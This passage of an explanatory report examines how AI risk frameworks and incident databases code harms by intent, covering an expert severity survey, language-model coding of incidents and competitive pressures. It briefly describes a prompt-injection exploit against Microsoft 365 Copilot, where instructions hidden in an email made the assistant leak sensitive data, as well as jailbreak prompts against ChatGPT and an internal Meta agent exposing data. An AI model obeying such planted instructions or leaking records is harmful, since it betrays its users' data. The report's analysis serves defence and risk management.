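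Calculating the three shares within each framework and then averaging them would give a better measure, because every framework would have equal weight and a few long lists would no longer dominate the result. The public database links each entry to its source, so a user can do this with a spreadsheet. The averages would still describe what authors write about.

### Frequent mentions and serious harm

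Counting how often a risk is mentioned is a poor way to set priorities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guidance for AI assistants recommends the Repository for questions about which risks exist, and a separate expert survey for questions about which matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey, which took place in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's answers and reasons. They rated the same 24 subdomains for harm over the next five years, with each expert covering those within their expertise.

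Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of the Repository's entries, but it was among the five most severe risks in the survey. Its average severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that organizations and governments took no further steps against AI risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries but was not among the top five.

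The five subdomains rated most serious in the survey vary in intent, so the survey does not suggest that intentional risks are the most serious. In the Repository, dangerous capabilities is mostly Intentional, as is weapons and cyberattacks. False information is mostly Unintentional, and power centralization and competitive dynamics are divided. The five averages are also very close, from 3.44 to 3.49. Even assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave five subdomains a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe. One of these was environmental harm, where two thirds of entries are Unintentional.

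These ratings are expert opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated estimates of how often such harms will happen. The experts also rated each subdomain as a whole, without separating its intentional and unintentional forms, so multiplying their severity scores by the Repository's intent shares would not show how much of the danger is deliberate. That calculation would assume that deliberate and accidental harms in the same subdomain are equally severe.

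## What the intent category is used for, and where it misleads

Researchers also use the Repository's categories to sort past harms. The largest such effort is the AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of mostly press reports about events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

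### How a language model assigns the codes

The company Arcola AI runs the software that codes the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version that Mylius built. For each incident, that version sent two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In response to the first, the model summarized the reports, listed the harms, and chose a domain, a subdomain and a level for entity, intent and timing. In response to the second, it rated how severe the harms were. The software also stored a short justification for each code so that users could look up the model's reasoning.

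The model rated severity from the list of harms alone, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports led to errors. But it chose the intent code after reading the full reports, so commentary such as a journalist blaming somebody could have affected that code.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the coding. Two experts coded 10 incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer for each. Eight language models coded the same incidents. On the Causal Taxonomy, each model matched the agreed answers more often than the experts had matched each other before their discussion.

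This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about intent. The score combines entity, intent and timing, and timing is easy to classify because almost all incidents happen after deployment. The comparison also favors the models. Suppose the two experts agreed on 24 of the 30 judgments and settled each of the other six in favor of one expert or the other. Each expert would then match an average of 27 final answers, so a model that matched 25 would beat the experts' agreement with each other (24) but still do worse than the average expert.

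The Initiative plans a larger study and intends to recode the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. The recoding may change the counts by intent.

### Half of the incidents are intentional

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents are Intentional, which would be around 800 of the 1,600. The AI Incident Database gives exact counts for a smaller set of 988, of which 560 are Unintentional (57%), 416 Intentional (42%) and 12 Other (1%). This set is probably from early 2025, since its description mentions 23 subdomains and the MIT team added a 24th that April. If the codes for those 988 incidents haven't changed, roughly 60% of the incidents added since then are Intentional.

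The share of incidents classed as Intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, as did the share caused by humans. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew as a share of incidents, while incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell as a share. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviewed 108 incidents added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that the largest group was impersonation for profit, especially fake investment offers.

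A falling share of accidents doesn't mean that accidents are becoming rarer, because their number can stay the same or rise when the total grows quickly. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incident reports grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. If a database had 100 accidents in each of two years while deliberate harms went from 50 to 150, the Intentional share would rise from 33% to 60% with no change in the number of accidents.

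Reporting is also voluntary, so the counts depend on what people notice and submit. Journalists prefer striking stories, so they are more likely to cover a faked video of a celebrity than a scheduling program that makes shifts unpredictable. The database's staff also affect the sample through their choice of where to search. In a roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) described concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents it had missed. Such searches make the database more complete, but a rise in some kind of incident may partly reflect where staff searched.

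Another problem is that each incident counts once, whatever its size. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica analyzed its scores for more than 18,000 people and found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. A database can record all of these errors as one incident, just as it would a scam with one victim.

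The entity codes can also mislead. Of the 988 incidents, 699 are coded AI, 281 Human and 8 Other. Even if all 289 Human and Other incidents were Intentional, at least 127 of the 416 Intentional incidents would have to be coded AI. Very few of these can involve an AI system pursuing its own goals, because only 8 incidents in the whole AI safety domain fall outside "lack of capability or robustness". The model probably coded the tool as the entity in many cases where a human coder would have chosen the person using it. Counting the incidents that involve malicious people therefore requires reading the incident summaries rather than relying on the codes.

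### Why so few incidents are Other

About 1% of incidents are coded Other for intent, compared with 30% of the Repository's coded entries. This is partly because frameworks describe kinds of harm, while news reports describe specific events. For example, the statement that AI could violate privacy leaves intent open, but a story about a man who cloned a voice to steal money shows that the harm was intentional.

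That can't be the whole explanation, because human coders who worked from the same database were unsure much more often. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded an early set of 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". Two people coded each incident independently and used "unclear" when the evidence was contradictory or insufficient.

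The older incidents may have been harder to judge, but the language model may also guess more often. It uses Other just as rarely for entity and timing, with 8 incidents each. A researcher could check whether it is guessing by looking up its codes for the 24 incidents that CSET found unclear. If most of them now have a definite code, the 1% is due more to the model than to clearer reports.

### Why CSET counted fewer deliberate harms

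Much of the gap between CSET's 4% and the tracker's half probably comes from the sample. The most common uses of AI in CSET's 100 incidents were decision support, self-driving vehicles and recommendation engines. They did not include image and voice generators, which now account for many deliberate harms.

The definitions differ too. CSET's coders chose "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. The Repository's test concerns the harm, which can be unforeseen even when the system works exactly as planned.

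Hoffmann, who works at CSET, later sorted incidents by how the harm came about. She identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Group | Mechanism | Example from Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Harm by design | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| Intentional | AI misuse | Forum users make a voice generator imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
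| Intentional | Attacks on AI systems | Users write prompts that get ChatGPT past its safeguards |
| Unintentional | AI failures | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates how much home care disabled people need |
| Unintentional | Failures of human oversight | Reviewers trust voice recognition software that flags 97% of English test recordings as suspicious |
| Unintentional | Integration harm | Starbucks scheduling software gives workers unstable hours |

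Hoffmann then applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common, with 89, and most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. Her figures are not directly comparable with the tracker's, since an incident can have several mechanisms. She also treated harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which lowers the intentional count. She sees intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle.

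The Starbucks case can count as intentional or unintentional, depending on the definition. The software did what its designers wanted, so CSET's early coders would probably have called the incident "deliberate or expected". Hoffmann classifies it as unintentional because Starbucks is unlikely to have wanted to cause its staff hardship. Under the Repository's definition, the answer depends on whether the company expected the unstable hours. A claim such as "half of AI incidents are deliberate" is therefore usable only with a date, a sample and a definition.

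### Finding gaps and choosing safeguards

In risk management, the intent category is more useful for suggesting risks to consider than as a source of statistics. A company that wants to test a chatbot can filter the public database for Intentional entries on security to get ideas for attacks, and for Unintentional entries to get ideas for failures.

A company can also use the intent category to check its risk register, the list of risks it has identified. It can label each risk by intent and count the labels within each subdomain. If all its privacy risks are accidents, it has probably not thought enough about attackers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a related comparison, by type of harm rather than intent, between risks in developers' documentation, the Repository and real incidents.

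The Repository also has gaps, so it should not be the only point of comparison. Only about 2% of its entries on unfair discrimination are Intentional, yet Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups that labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search would return them for that phrase. She also describes TikTok users who mass-reported posts by minority creators so that automated moderation would remove them. A company that checked its register only against published frameworks could easily miss attacks like these.

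Intent also affects which safeguards will work. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI systems with technical standards. This advice is based only on whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Training helps people who make mistakes, but it won't do much to stop deliberate harm such as fraud, and about 60% of the human-caused entries are Intentional.

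Choosing a safeguard requires knowing who intends the harm, not just that it is intentional. If the developer intends it, as with an app for making sexual images of classmates, a government can ban the product. If only the user does, the developer can restrict what the system produces, but Hoffmann points out that a filter against phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too. In 48 of her 200 incidents, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing system or built one to do harm.

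### One privacy leak, two sets of controls

If a company has an AI assistant that can read customer records, some of those records could leak by accident. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a case from March 2026 in which an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees not authorized to see it.

It could also be an attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's email and documents. Security testers hid instructions in an email, and the assistant then gave the testers sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

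To prevent accidents, the company can remove personal details from training data, set clear permissions for each employee, and test whether ordinary requests reveal anything they shouldn't. These tests would not have found the Copilot flaw, because ordinary users don't hide instructions in their emails. To defend against attackers, the company needs testers who try to break the system. It should also treat text from emails and websites as untrusted, and watch for unusual patterns of requests.

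Limiting the records that an assistant can reach helps whether a request is careless or malicious, because the assistant can't reveal a file that it can't open. That makes this control a good place to start when a risk's intent is coded as Other.

After a leak, the company has to find out whether it was intentional, or it may fix the wrong problem. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack the evidence needed to tell, such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. They recommend that companies keep activity logs and make them available to investigators. The same lack of evidence limits every count of incidents by intent, since the people classifying the incidents have only the public reports.

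### Intent in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. According to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the compliance software company Enzai, the Code's first draft listed intent as one feature of a systemic risk's "nature", along with the risk's origin and the actors driving it. The law firm Freshfields explained that these features were meant to influence how companies assess and reduce each risk.

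The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists what companies must report after a serious incident, and intent is not a separate item. Companies must describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including how anyone got around the safeguards, so intent will often be clear from the report anyway. The Code also defines "insider threats" to include both intentional and unintentional harm, covering hostile acts by people or AI systems with inside access as well as accidental leaks of a model.

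### Harms that come from competition

The main objection to sorting risks by intent is older than the Repository. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before a harm, such as a person misusing the system or a component failing, and away from the conditions that made the harm likely.

The European railway network before the First World War is a historical example of a technology that may have contributed to harm without being misused or malfunctioning. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

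They also discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

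A coder would probably mark the crash as Human and Unintentional, since the engineers meant to disable the brake but did not expect a death. That code is defensible, but a reader could take it to mean that the remedy is more careful engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that changing one person's behavior often barely changes the risk, because the next person faces the same pressure. They favor rules and legal liability that apply to every competitor, so that being careful doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

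The objection is weaker against the Repository than against a simple choice between misuse and accident. "Unintentional" covers any unexpected outcome, including one from a system that works perfectly, so the railway case fits. The Domain Taxonomy also has a subdomain for competitive dynamics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural view to complement the misuse and accident views, not replace them. A company can follow this advice by adding a column to its risk register for the pressures that make each risk more likely, whatever its intent code.

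Incident data are a worse guide to structural harms. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* applies to individual incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Hoffmann makes the same point about AI's effects on education and its energy use. These harms rarely appear in counts of incidents by intent, and many come from ordinary decisions by people who don't intend them.

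A related objection is that many harms have both human and AI causes. Slattery and colleagues accept this, writing that the Causal Taxonomy "simplifies a more complex reality". They say their Other category, with 21% of coded risks, holds cases that were ambiguous or involved an interaction.

This is only a partial answer. The 21% is the share of entries coded Other for entity, not for intent, and it combines real interactions with vague passages, so a user can't filter for the interactions. The answer also doesn't cover competition. When several companies rush out unsafe products because each fears the others, the entity is clearly Human, so the entry won't be in that 21%.
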